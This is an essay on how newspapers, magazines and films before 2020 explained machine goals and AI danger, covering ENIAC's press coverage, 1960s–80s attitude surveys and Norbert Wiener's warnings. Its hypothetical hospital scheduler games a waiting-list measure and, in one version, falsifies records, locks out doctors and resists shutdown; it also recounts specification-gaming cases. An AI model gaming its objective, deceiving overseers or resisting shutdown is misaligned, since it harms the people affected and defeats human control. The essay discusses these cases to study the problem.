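# How popular media described machine goals and AI danger before 2020

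## Three accounts of what a machine wants

Up to the end of 2019, newspapers, magazines, television news and feature films repeatedly gave three explanations for why an artificial intelligence (AI) would do harm. In the first, the machine only follows orders, and the orders are bad. In the second, it has come to want something for itself, usually power or survival. In the third, it is very effective at pursuing a goal somebody gave it, but does so in a way nobody intended.

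### The obedient, the ambitious and the literal machine

The *obedient machine* has no aims. It does only what its programmers specified, so any harm comes from human error or misuse. The idea is older than the electronic computer. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) quoted Ada Lovelace's 1842 remark that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) likewise told *Fortune*'s business readers that a computer's conclusions follow logically from the data and program people give it. Burck relied heavily on Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher whose checkers program regularly beat him. Samuel had written in *Science* in 1960 that a machine "does not possess a will", and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules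 the programmer wrote (reproduced in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

The *ambitious machine* acquires humanlike motives. It wants to stay switched on, resents its makers, or wants to rule them. The famous examples come from fiction. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report by the Royal Society and a Cambridge research centre, treats Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) as the model for these stories and traces them through to the *Terminator* films, although Shelley's creature is flesh, not machinery. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that the drives of despots and killers come from natural selection in one species of primate, and that an intelligent system need not share them.

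If Pinker is right, the idea of the ambitious machine rests on a mistake about psychology. His objection does not apply to the *literal machine*, which needs no such drives. It is a capable machine that pursues the goal it was given by means its makers did not foresee or want. AI researchers call this specification gaming, and laboratories have produced small, harmless cases of it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the problem from the AI company DeepMind, describes a 2017 experiment whose designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm according to the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of stacking the blocks, the arm earned the reward by flipping the red one over, which raised its bottom face, a move nobody had programmed.

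### A hospital waiting list

A hypothetical hospital has 4,000 people waiting for operations. Its managers install a computer system and tell it to shorten the waiting list. A year later the list has halved, and an inquiry finds that dozens of patients died after their names disappeared from it.

In the obedient version, a programmer wrote a rule that struck off anyone who failed to answer a letter within fourteen days. The computer applied it to everyone, including people who were in another hospital when the letter came. The rule caused the harm, and the blame falls on the programmer, or on a manager who asked for the rule knowing that it would make the figures look better. A trial run on old records would have caught the mistake, and audits with penalties might have deterred the misuse.

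A screenwriter would probably write a more ambitious version, in which the system learns that the managers plan to replace it and does not want to end. It falsifies the records, locks the doctors out and lets patients die if they might expose it. The blame now falls mainly on the machine, and partly on the people vain enough to build it. Prevention means never giving a machine such motives, or keeping it from controlling the locks and making sure people can shut it off.

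The literal version requires no bad rule or bad character. The managers tell the system to reduce the number of names on the list and let it experiment with appointment times, clinics and the wording of letters. It learns that frail patients tend to decline a six o'clock morning appointment forty miles away. Under the hospital's ordinary procedure, anyone who declines twice goes back to their family doctor, so the system sends out many of these appointments to shorten the list.

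Here the harm comes from the gap between the count and what the managers wanted, which was for sick people to get treatment sooner. Blame is harder to place because the managers chose the measure but neither ordered nor imagined the early appointments, and the code contains no instruction to drive frail people away. To prevent the harm, the managers would need a better measure, perhaps the number of patients treated, weighted by urgency. They would also need to watch how the system was getting its results and be able to stop it in time.

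### Where the accounts blur

The obedient machine and the literal machine are easy to confuse, since both follow instructions and in both stories a person gave an instruction that turned out badly. *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, adds to the confusion by illustrating the literal machine with a car that it calls "obedient". A passenger asks the car to get to the airport as fast as possible and arrives chased by helicopters and covered in vomit.

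One way to tell them apart is to imagine a more capable machine. A computer a thousand times faster, applying the fourteen-day rule, would take the same patients off the list, only sooner. The literal system is dangerous because it is capable, and with more room to experiment it may discover ways of shrinking the list that a cruder system would miss. A scheduler that could only fill gaps in the surgeons' timetable would have shortened the list by getting more patients into surgery. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about learning algorithms. When the objective is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm, unable to find that solution, ends up closer to what the designers intended.

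Someone who sees machines as obedient can reply that people wrote the learning program too, so the error is still human. Samuel's remark about derived intentions makes the same point, and it may well be right about who is responsible, but it doesn't settle whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. Turing answered Lovelace by reporting that machines often surprised him, and added that it is a fallacy to suppose that a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that designers may be able to understand their machine in principle, but so much more slowly than it acts that their understanding comes too late to prevent harm.

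The literal machine can also resemble the ambitious one. The Future of Life Institute imagines a superintelligent system, far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, that is re-engineering the climate and treats human attempts to stop it as a threat. The hospital system might likewise block a manager who tried to switch it off, because the list would grow again without it. On screen, this would look like a will to live. The system remains the literal machine as long as its resistance serves the goal people assigned, and becomes the ambitious machine once it values survival or power for its own sake. Journalists often did not distinguish between the two. Burck opened the *Fortune* article with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until it nearly drowns him, and Frankenstein's vengeful monster, and presented both as examples of one age-old fear.

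Much of the coverage used none of the three accounts. Of the fears Burck listed in 1964, unemployment was the one that worried "columnists and commentators", and a writer can discuss unemployment without any view of what a computer wants. The emphasis was similar half a century later. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that news coverage before the arrival of chatbots dwelt far more on productivity and efficiency than on governance or ethics. Not mentioning goals was therefore probably the most common treatment, though this is an inference, because media studies rarely coded a machine's motive. A report of this kind on the hospital would give the price of the system and the number of clerks it replaced, and might add that "an algorithm" had removed patients from the list, without explaining why.

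### Framing, and how researchers measure it

Communication scholars call such choices framing, and Entman (1993) gave a widely used definition in *Framing*. A writer frames a subject by selecting parts of it and making them prominent, so that the text favours one definition of the problem, one explanation of its cause, one moral judgement and one remedy. Entman's example is the cold-war frame in American foreign news, in which civil wars were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, their atheistic aggression was the grounds for condemnation, and American support for the other side was the remedy. The three hospital stories present the same problem, dead patients and a misleading list, but differ on the cause, judgement and remedy. A frame need not include all four elements, and Entman holds that what it omits may guide an audience as much as what it includes. The report that blames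 "an algorithm" without further explanation also frames the event, though it presents a problem and hardly any cause.

Content analysis is the systematic coding of texts, by people or software, to count what appears in them. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) uses a version that splits frames into Entman's four elements and examines each. For machine goals, the cause is the most revealing element. A coder would record the cause of the danger given in each article: a human mistake, the machine's own desires, a badly stated goal, or nothing in particular.

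Sentiment analysis uses software to score how positive or negative the language of a text is. All three hospital stories would score as negative, so the score could not distinguish them. A negative score can also reflect the general negativity of news rather than a view about AI. In news from 2022 to 2024, Piper and Pearman estimated that 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8% of comparison articles on other subjects.

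Topic modelling software groups articles by words that tend to occur together, and the researcher decides what each group is about. It would probably group the hospital example with articles about health. Agenda-setting, a term Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced in 1972, is the claim that the more attention the media give an issue, the more important the public thinks it is. Heavy coverage could therefore make people worry about AI without teaching them any particular account of the danger.

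### Two senses of "dominant"

An account of machine danger can dominate by appearing most often or by being the one audiences notice and remember, and these may be different accounts. Entman defines salience as making information "more noticeable, meaningful, or memorable to audiences", and lists placement, repetition and familiar cultural symbols among the ways to achieve it. Even a single mention in an obscure part of a text can be highly salient if it fits what a reader already believes. Entman therefore criticises coders who add up the positive and negative messages in a text and treat the total as its meaning.

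The Royal Society report names the Terminator as the image of choice for many British news outlets when they discussed AI safety. That judgement came out of workshops with more than 150 experts, where nobody had counted the pictures, so it is better evidence of what informed observers noticed than of how often editors used the image. Readers may also remember an image that appears in only a small share of coverage. If a newspaper ran ninety articles a year on AI products and profits and ten on AI danger, each of the ten with a picture of the Terminator, most of its coverage would include no account of the machine's goals, but a reader might well remember the Terminator a year later.

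Pictures are a further difficulty because they can contradict the text beside them. The Future of Life Institute complained that articles about Stephen Hawking's warnings typically carried a picture of an evil-looking robot with a weapon. An article may therefore explain the literal machine carefully but show the ambitious one, and a coder who works only from the text will miss the picture.

### What would show that coverage changed minds

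Finding a frame in a newspaper does not show that it influenced anyone, because, as Entman explains, salience depends on the reader as well as the text. The Royal Society report warned that exaggerated fears "may contribute to misinformed debate", with "potentially significant consequences". The academy's announcement, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), dropped the word "potentially". Neither document measured an effect on attitudes.

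The usual evidence that alarming stories cause public worry is that the stories become more frequent as surveys find more people worried, but this could happen for other reasons. Editors may have noticed the worry first and commissioned stories to suit it, or a single event, such as a computer's victory over a human champion, may have produced both. The totals also don't show whether the people who read the stories were the people who changed their minds. Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes European survey data in which differences in media framing are "linked" to differences in public perception. But countries also differ in their labour markets, politics and experience of automation, and any of these might explain the link.

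A survey experiment avoids most of these problems. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different texts or images and compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except what they were shown, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the text or image. To show how strong framing can be, Entman uses a study in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. The cautious programme was chosen by 72% of people when it was described as saving 200 lives, but by only 22% when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths.

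In an equivalent experiment on machine goals, researchers would give each of three groups a different version of the hospital story and a fourth group an unrelated text, then ask all four who was to blame and what the government should do. Even a large difference between the groups would only show how people respond minutes after reading an assigned text. Outside an experiment, people skip articles, come across rival ones and forget what they read, so the researchers would have to question the participants again weeks later.

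To study the effects of real coverage, researchers can interview the same people before and after a film or a burst of news and record who saw it. But people who choose to see a film about killer robots may already differ from those who don't. Better evidence comes from cases where access differs by accident, such as when a strike closes one city's newspapers but not those of a similar city. If opinion about machines then changed only in the city that still had newspapers, the newspapers would be a plausible cause.

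## Robots and electronic brains, 1920 to 1963

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* portrayed artificial workers who seek power a generation before the electronic computer existed. Published in Czech in 1920 and first staged in Prague early the next year, it introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, the Czech word for forced labour. The robots are made of flesh, not metal, and a factory sells them around the world as cheap labour. They have no wishes until a visitor named Helena persuades one of the factory's scientists to make them more like people. Some of them then begin to hate. A robot called Radius tells Helena that it wants no master and wants to be master over others, and by the end of the revolt the robots have killed every human being except one.

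Theatres in New York and London soon staged translations of the play, and "robot" passed into English. By February 1946, American newspapers were freely using the word for a very large calculating machine, but they mostly left out the idea of robots revolting.

### The unveiling of ENIAC

Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, for the US Army, which wanted faster firing tables for its guns. They finished it three months after the Japanese surrender. It weighed 30 tons and had more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. On 14 February 1946 the War Department showed it to the press. Arthur Burks, the mathematician who ran the demonstration, announced that he would add 5,000 numbers together, pushed a button and had the answer in a second, before the reporters had looked up. ENIAC then calculated the path of an artillery shell in 20 seconds.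 The shell would have spent 30 seconds in the air, and a person doing the same calculation by hand needed three days.

In *ENIAC* (1995), the computer scientist Dianne Martin examined 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles about the ENIAC computer from 1946 and 1947. The articles came from the personal files of two computer inventors, held in an archive of court papers, and Martin assumed they were representative of the press as a whole. With few exceptions, she coded only the headlines, reasoning that many readers go no further. She recorded the nouns used to identify the machine, the adjectives used for its qualities and the verbs used for its actions. The recurring nouns were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer. The qualities were speed, intelligence, infallibility and consciousness.

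Martin reproduced 36 of the headlines, sorted into five groups. She did not report how many headlines fell into each group in all, but counting those 36 gives a rough idea of the mix.

| How the headline described ENIAC | Headlines reproduced | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A calculator or computer | 11 | "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering" (*New York Times*) |
| A brain | 8 | "Magic Brain Spurs Science and Technology" (*New York World-Telegram*) |
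| Fast and intelligent | 7 | "New Mechanical 'Einstein' Called Fastest Calculator" (*Jacksonville Journal*) |
| A robot | 5 | "Robot to Yield Weather Data" (*Philadelphia Inquirer*) |
| A person or creature | 5 | "It Won't Mind the Baby - Yet; But Little Else Stops 'ENIAC'" (*New York Post*) |

Martin chose these 36 headlines as illustrations, so they don't show how common each description was across the press. The largest group describes ENIAC as a calculator or a computer, sometimes a dazzling one. None of the headlines describes it as wanting anything. They credit it with speed, accuracy and brainpower. A reader who believed them all would have thought the Army owned a brilliant machine, but would have had no particular reason to think it had goals of its own.

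Even the most ominous comparison in the collection follows this pattern. On 26 February the *Los Alamos Times*, the paper of the town where scientists had designed the atomic bomb, called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein" in the body of an article, not the headline. The writer explained that the machine could do in one step calculations that would give a human brain days of headaches, and without the mistakes. The comparison conveyed the machine's size and strength and did not suggest that it bore a grudge like the monster's.

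In the *New York Times* that same year, the science writer Waldemar Kaempffert came closest to attributing a motive to machines when he reported from a meeting of electrical engineers that computing machines "behave as if they had a will of their own". *The Undaunted Ambition of American Entrepreneurs and Inventors and the Incredible Hype*, by the technology writer Gil Press (2018), quotes the passage, which also includes an engineer's joke that an absent colleague couldn't bear to leave his new robot at home alone, as though it were a baby.

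Photographs of ENIAC may have done more than the headlines to suggest that the machine was in charge. Newspapers passed over a group portrait of the eight men responsible for ENIAC and instead printed pictures of a huge room full of wires and switches, with small human figures moving about inside. To Martin, the people looked like the machine's servants, as in Fritz Lang's 1927 film *Metropolis*, but nobody knows whether readers in 1946 saw them that way.

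### "Only what it's told"

Corrections to the image of ENIAC as a robot or brain began on the first day of coverage, sometimes directly below the headlines they contradicted. Under the headline "Army 'Robot Brain' Does 100 Years Math in 2 Hours", the *New York Journal-American* reported the War Department's caution that ENIAC did not replace original human thinking and that the world would still need minds like Einstein's to formulate the ideas. A study of headlines alone would classify this article with those that presented computers as robots or brains, even though its text described a machine that followed instructions.

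John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors, made the same point to the *Baltimore Sun*. He made it better in October, in reply to a high-school student who had written to him about doing algebra on a computer. Mauchly answered that a calculating machine doesn't know how to do algebra, only arithmetic. A person must first work out which arithmetic processes it should carry out, and that may take a good deal of advanced mathematics. Bigger and faster machines would therefore make trained mathematicians more necessary.

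In Britain, the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tried out ENIAC in Philadelphia, described it soberly in the journal *Nature*. *The Times* of London followed with an article headed "An Electronic Brain" on 1 November 1946. Hartree wrote to the editor at once to object, and the paper printed his letter the following week under a headline calling the phrase "A Misleading Term". His objection made little difference. In the week of Hartree's letter, the British government's research department issued a press release announcing a new computer as an "Automatic Brain".

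That press release suggests that newspapers were not solely to blame for the idea of computers as brains. The historians Thomas Haigh, Mark Priestley and Crispin Rope, whose argument Press reports, point out that many of the pioneers thought of computers as artificial brains. John von Neumann, in the draft report that became a founding text of computer design, compared the machine's components to the neurons of higher animals. Edmund Berkeley's book *Giant Brains* (1949) concluded that a machine can think. According to the three historians, most people in the field had moved away from the comparison by the 1950s, but by then the public had taken it up.

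A single magazine article could present computers both as humanlike and as machines that only follow orders. The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950), by John Kobler, introduced the new computers as "electronic monsters", human enough to play gin rummy and have nervous breakdowns. It then quoted people who built them. Howard Aiken of Harvard, infuriated by the talk of brains, said that his machines "can't think any more than a stone". Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, said that no machine could take the scientist's place. Norbert Wiener, by contrast, saw startling parallels between the machines and the human nervous system. Kobler explained that "the robot can do only what it's told" and will produce nonsense if its orders contain nonsense.

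The idea that computers only follow orders was reassuring for several reasons. If a computer only follows orders, it cannot take over the part of a scientist's or manager's job that involves deciding what to do. It also cannot turn on anyone, and when something goes wrong, the fault can be traced to a person and corrected. But such a machine would obey anyone, and some of the experts in Kobler's article feared what a Hitler or a Stalin might do with one. The idea still suited companies selling computers very well, and the industry spent money promoting it.

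Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* reports that Charles Yood, then a doctoral student in history, found boxes of newspaper cartoons, magazine articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s in IBM's archives, many of them about the fear of computers in the office. In one cartoon, a tearful executive standing over a computer confesses a sentimental attachment to one of its buttons, because it does the job he had when he first joined the firm. In another, a boss shouts at an employee for thinking, which is now the electronic brain's job. In the 1957 film *Desk Set*, a computer dismisses an entire research department, then the head of the network, and finally the engineer who installed it, who isn't on the payroll. The joke depends on the machine being stupid rather than hostile.

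Yood argues that the brain metaphor both helped people understand computers and frightened them, and that the business-machine industry had to respond with a full-scale publicity campaign, which included testimony to Congress. The campaign sought to counter the idea that electronic brains destroyed jobs. On dismissals, a 1961 government study of 20 companies gave the industry some support, finding that only nine of the 2,800 employees affected by the arrival of a large computer lost their jobs. Yood adds that this figure makes the companies look better than they were, since some moved people to other departments and relied on marriage and pregnancy to reduce their female staff.

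The saying that a computer does "only what it's told" became common, and a few people in computing came to find it too simple. *the computer and invasion of privacy 7* (2020) reproduces a comment of July 1966 in which Burton Squires called the remark essentially true but "practically false". Squires wrote that it ignores speed, rather like saying that a car won't take you anywhere you can't walk. A car is about 15 times faster than walking, and a computer of the day was about a million times faster than pencil and paper. His objection was that such a large difference in speed changes what people can do with a machine, which the saying obscures. He did not attribute a mind to the computer, which, like a car, still depended on the skill of its designers and its driver.

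### Lee's two attitudes

In May 1963, seventeen years after ENIAC's unveiling, interviewers asked a cross-section of 3,000 Americans what they thought of computers. Robert Lee, a sociologist who advised IBM on public attitudes, analysed the answers. He described the study in *The Computer's Public Image*, a 1966 article in the computer trade magazine *Datamation*, and published it in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970. The 1966 article describes the results in "simple qualitative terms", without percentages, so it shows which beliefs went together and which Lee judged to be stronger, but not how many people held each one.

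The questionnaire asked people whether they agreed with a series of statements about computers, and Lee looked for groups of statements that the same people tended to accept. He found two. In the first, the computer was a beneficial tool that helped business, sped up science and mattered to the space programme. Lee called this the mainstream view. The second was an "undercurrent of uneasiness", in which the computer was an autonomous thinking machine, a kind of superbrain that solved problems ordinary people couldn't begin to understand.

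Lee described the two attitudes as completely independent. How much a person admired computers as tools gave no clue to how uneasy that person felt about thinking machines. If the attitudes were opposites, people who scored high on one would score low on the other, and a single question about whether someone was for or against computers would capture both. Plenty of people could be excited and disturbed at once. A newspaper that praised computers and one that called them brains were therefore not necessarily influencing the same reader in opposite ways.

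The survey is also the best available evidence of whether the makers' corrections had reached the public, and it suggests that they mostly had not. People understood well enough that the computer was a general-purpose device for solving problems, but they had very little idea of the role of programmers and programs, or of the principle of "garbage in, garbage out". Many concluded that the machine could solve anything and was always right. Lee thought this was false, and dangerous because it encouraged awe of something supposedly independent of human will. He was an IBM consultant writing for people in the computer business, and the remedy he implied was the one IBM had been offering all along.

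According to Lee, people were uneasy mainly about the idea that a machine could think, which they had believed only humans could do, and which made them feel inferior. Lee was firm that automation and lost jobs were not the main cause. The industry's campaign, however, addressed the fear of losing jobs. Lee and the campaign may have been concerned with different people. Yood's cartoons deal with office workers in the 1950s, who had an obvious reason to worry about their jobs, while Lee's sample covered the whole country. If Lee was right about the country as a whole, the campaign addressed the lesser of the public's two worries.

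Lee's survey established that many Americans were bothered by a machine that thought, but its statements don't show whether they believed such a machine would also want anything. The statements included "they can think like a human being thinks" and "electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening". Another was that machines may someday "be running our lives for us". Someone could agree with that one while imagining either a machine seizing power or a society that had lazily handed over its decisions, and the answer would look the same.

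Among college-educated people without technical training, those who came across computers through work or acquaintances were less uneasy than those who did not, and among people in direct contact with the machines the unease had almost vanished. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had found much the same among about 60 users of a shared computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Familiarity may have reduced the unease, but people who are comfortable with computers may also be more likely to seek jobs near them. Lee doubted that the pattern would hold once non-technical people encountered programs that adapted to them and answered in conversation.

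### Later surveys, and a different answer from Australia

The American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), a professional body, and *Time* magazine ran the next large American survey in 1971. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), a January notice in an engineers' magazine, probably refers to it. In the 1971 survey, 54% of people agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and 40% disagreed. Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) put the same statement to 300 adults four years later and found that 37% agreed and 50% disagreed. The magazine took this as a positive shift in attitudes, though 300 people is a small sample for judging a national trend.

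In the later survey, 67% of adults agreed that programmers and operators make mistakes but that computers are for the most part free of error, and 19% disagreed. Only about one in ten thought that computers went wrong at least a tenth of the time. Creative Computing marked these as the correct answers. 73% of adults also agreed that a computer is a tool just like a hammer or a lathe. So by the mid-1970s, most people in this small sample held something like the obedient account, at least about errors. However, agreeing with the statement about mistakes meant both blaming people, as Mauchly would have wished, and believing that computers were nearly infallible, which was one of the misconceptions Lee had complained about. An engineer and someone in awe of the electronic brain could therefore both have agreed with it.

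Perry Morrison gave Lee's questions to students at the University of New England in New South Wales, and his results, published in 1983, seemed to differ from Lee's. Noble and O'Connor (1986) report in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* that the strongest pattern in Lee's American answers was the "beneficial tool" cluster, while the strongest in Morrison's was a negative cluster. It combined fears that computers would take jobs and dehumanise people with doubts about their reliability and their power over individual lives.

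Morrison reported a good deal of concern, but the statistical result alone does not show that Australians in the 1980s were more frightened of computers than Americans in the 1960s. Factor analysis groups statements that people answer in similar ways, then ranks the groups by how much of the variation between people each accounts for. A negative factor in first place means that the students differed from one another most consistently in how much they distrusted computers. It could have come first even if most of them distrusted computers only a little and a minority distrusted them a lot.

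In 1984 Noble and O'Connor put fifteen statements, several of them Lee's, to users of the library catalogue at Morrison's university, and got 271 usable sets of answers. Distrust was again the first factor, accounting for 17.9% of the variation, against 13.9% for positive acceptance. One statement in the distrust factor was that computers "have their own minds, which the user is powerless to alter", but it was among those that users rejected most firmly, with an average score of 5.7 on a scale where low numbers meant agreement. The warning that computers could serve evil purposes in the wrong hands averaged 3.1. These users worried much more about people misusing computers than about computers acting on their own, and 95.6% of them were content with the library's computer catalogue.

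The difference may not be due to country. Noble and O'Connor also describe a 1982 study of accountants, lawyers, pharmacists and physicians in Baltimore. Its first factor closely resembled Lee's view of the computer as a beneficial tool, and its second was a view of the computer as dehumanising and impersonal. The students in New South Wales and the professionals in Baltimore differ in age and work as well as nationality, and both groups were studied two decades after Lee's.

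### Did the headlines shape attitudes?

Martin believed that the ENIAC headlines did much to shape the public's idea of a computer, and that their influence lasted for decades. In her account, the press led people to expect wonderful brains, and enthusiasm turned into distrust when the real machines disappointed. Her evidence is that surveys from Lee's onwards, including one as late as 1991, found a significant number of people who still saw computers as "awesome thinking machines", matching the image that newspapers had been printing since 1946.

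Lee's study gives this some support. Very few Americans in 1963 had seen a computer, and Lee thought most of what they knew came from newspaper stories and television, such as election-night broadcasts. Any notion the public had of a superbrain therefore probably came from the press. The unease was also greatest among the educated people who had the least contact with real machines, as one would expect if they were relying on what they read.

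But Martin had no measure of attitudes from before February 1946, so she could not show that they changed. The first survey she could use came seventeen years later. Many of the adults interviewed had been children at the time of the unveiling, and all of them had since been exposed to years of films, cartoons and advertisements. They were also asked whether "electronic brain machines" were strange and frightening. Because the question supplied the metaphor, some of the people who agreed may never have used it themselves.

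The resemblance has other possible explanations. Scientists and government offices were calling computers brains without prompting from reporters. A machine that could calculate an artillery shell's path before the shell landed might also have awed people however soberly newspapers described it. As for the later disillusionment, Yood found that by the late 1950s computers had plainly failed to deliver the office savings that salesmen and consultants had promised, which would have annoyed buyers whatever newspapers had printed in 1946. Martin cites the communication researcher Joseph Klapper's view that the press contributes to public attitudes without being their primary cause, and her evidence fits that more modest claim quite well. Newspapers probably helped spread the term "electronic brain" and kept it in use, but how far it changed people's fears is guesswork.

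New York in February 1946 offered a better test of how headlines affect readers. On the same morning, the *Times* reported on an "Electronic Computer" and the *Herald Tribune* on an "Electronic 'Brain'". Martin had no interviews with the two papers' readers from that week and a year later. Such interviews would have revealed more about the effect of a headline than surveys in the 1960s could, although the two readerships were not identical.

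## Norbert Wiener's warning in the magazines, 1960 to 1964

On 27 December 1959, Norbert Wiener told a scientific meeting in Chicago that a machine could do exactly what its makers asked and still ruin them. Wiener taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Science* published the lecture in May 1960. The lecture is an early and unusually clear account of a machine that follows its instructions literally, but the journalists who took up Wiener's warning over the next four years mostly asked whether machines would seize control or replace workers.

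Wiener had tried to bring the idea to newspaper readers a decade earlier. In 1949 the editor of the *New York Times* asked him for an essay on the coming machine age, but rejected both drafts. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the surviving draft, in which Wiener predicted that machines would do what people asked of them and "not what we ought to ask them to do".

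### Winning on points

Wiener began the 1960 argument with programs that learn to play checkers. A simple program gives a fixed weight to each feature of a position, such as pieces gained or lost, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews finished games, works out which weights would have fitted best with winning, and uses them in later games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs clearly outplayed their programmers, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen. He therefore rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He objected even more to the conclusion people drew from this belief, that they could always step in and change the machine's course.

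Wiener then moved from checkers to nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that someone would use a learning machine to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine needs past games to learn from, but fighting enough nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. Its programmers would have to use war games, as military staffs do, and a war game needs a rule for deciding who has won. If that rule differs from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything people care about, including national survival.

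Wiener gave no scoring rule, but suppose the designers award ten points for every enemy missile base destroyed and subtract one for every city lost. An all-out attack that destroys 40 bases and loses 60 cities scores 340. Keeping the peace scores zero, so a machine that has learned the game well will attack. This requires no malfunction or malice. The designers meant the penalty to protect the cities, but never worked out how many lost cities the points for 40 bases would outweigh.

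Wiener argued that an officer would understand the plan too late to cancel it. He compared people in charge of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have sound muscles but fall over because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. Likewise, people may have a working off switch but not know until too late that they should use it. The historian Sungook Hong (2004) explains in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* why this worry was pressing in 1960. With bombers, a president had two or three hours before they reached the point of no return, but missiles left only a few minutes for the decision and nobody could call them back.

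Many people at the time feared that an accident would start a war. Hong mentions residents of Pomona, California, who worried that opening their automatic garage doors might launch guided missiles, because nearby missile tests had made the doors fly open. More reliable equipment would have removed that danger, but it would not have helped with Wiener's machine, which is dangerous even when it works properly.

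The same thing could happen in peacetime, even with a machine that was not very clever. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. AI researchers would now call this specification gaming. Wiener found the same pattern in old stories about magic, and he described magic as literal-minded. In W. W. Jacobs's tale "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200. A company official then tells him that factory machinery has killed his son and that the firm is sending £200 in consolation. Wiener advised checking, before starting a machine that nobody can stop in time, that its built-in purpose is what people actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

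A reporter who wanted a story about rebellious machines could find one in a passage of the article that doesn't involve a badly chosen scoring rule. Wiener wrote that slave owners wanted slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He thought clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. As machines grew more capable, he warned, the catastrophe foreseen by the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, in which machines rule mankind, came "nearer and nearer".

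### Headlines, a poem and a macabre joke

Newspapers were already telling that story before the Chicago lecture. In May 1959 the *New York Times* ran a report on Wiener headlined "Mankind Warned of Machine Peril", with a second line about a robot "brain" that could destroy its creators and users. The clippings that Freethink reproduces include "Machines That Think Held Evil" and, from 1960, "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". Reporters described Wiener as a new and better-educated Butler.

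These headlines are a small and slanted sample. Freethink reprinted the piece from Pessimists Archive, a project that collects past panics about technology and has an incentive to choose the most alarming clippings. The articles may also have explained a scoring rule that wouldn't fit in a headline. But "evil" and "taking over" suggest a machine of bad character, which is closer to Wiener's remarks about slaves than to the war game.

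In January 1961, *Harper's* printed a comic poem by Felicia Lamport in which machines built for compliance openly defy science and may "make mincemeat of Wieners". Hong treats the poem as a sign of a widespread Frankenstein fear. One comic poem is weak evidence for that, though Lamport evidently expected readers to recognise Wiener's name.

That spring *Life* ran a long feature by Warren R. Young called "The Machines Are Taking Over", with a warning in its subtitle that computers might soon outthink man. In the extracts given in Rough Type's *The machines are taking over*, Young described computers taking over jobs and moving into engineering, finance and business decisions. He predicted that they would tend to make middle management obsolete, and noted that they could already compose passable pop songs. He also described the Perceptron, a machine built by the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt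 that learned to recognise shapes. Young wrote that it was so complex that even Rosenblatt could no longer predict how it would react to a new problem.

Wiener's argument also starts with a learning machine that surprises its maker. Wiener then asked what such a machine would be trying to achieve, while Young asked who would be in charge. An expert assured Young that humans would remain supreme "if they take care". Young contrasted this with a joke that he said computer designers told each other. A weary programmer asks his all-knowing computer whether there is a God, and after some whirring it prints "THERE IS NOW". The image of the ambitious machine in *Life* therefore came partly from the computer industry's own jokes.

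Humour of this sort could also be only decorative. In the early 1960s Time's *Technology* column opened a report on a computing conference in Denver by imagining computers at conventions of their own, and reassured readers that for now "man still had the upper hand". The rest was a business story. One computer worked out the fruit mix for tutti-frutti ice cream, and another traced three generations of ancestry for any of 3.7 million registered Aberdeen Angus cattle in 40 seconds. A bakery's computer would soon test the cakes and make "electronic protests" if anyone had disobeyed it. Despite its humanlike language, the report gave no view on what a computer might want or why it might do harm.

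### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written the best-known checkers program of the kind Wiener described, replied to him in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, he answered Wiener's fables by writing, "A machine is not a genie." He defended the maxim Wiener had rejected, that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, allowing an exception only for occasional malfunctions. Samuel argued that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

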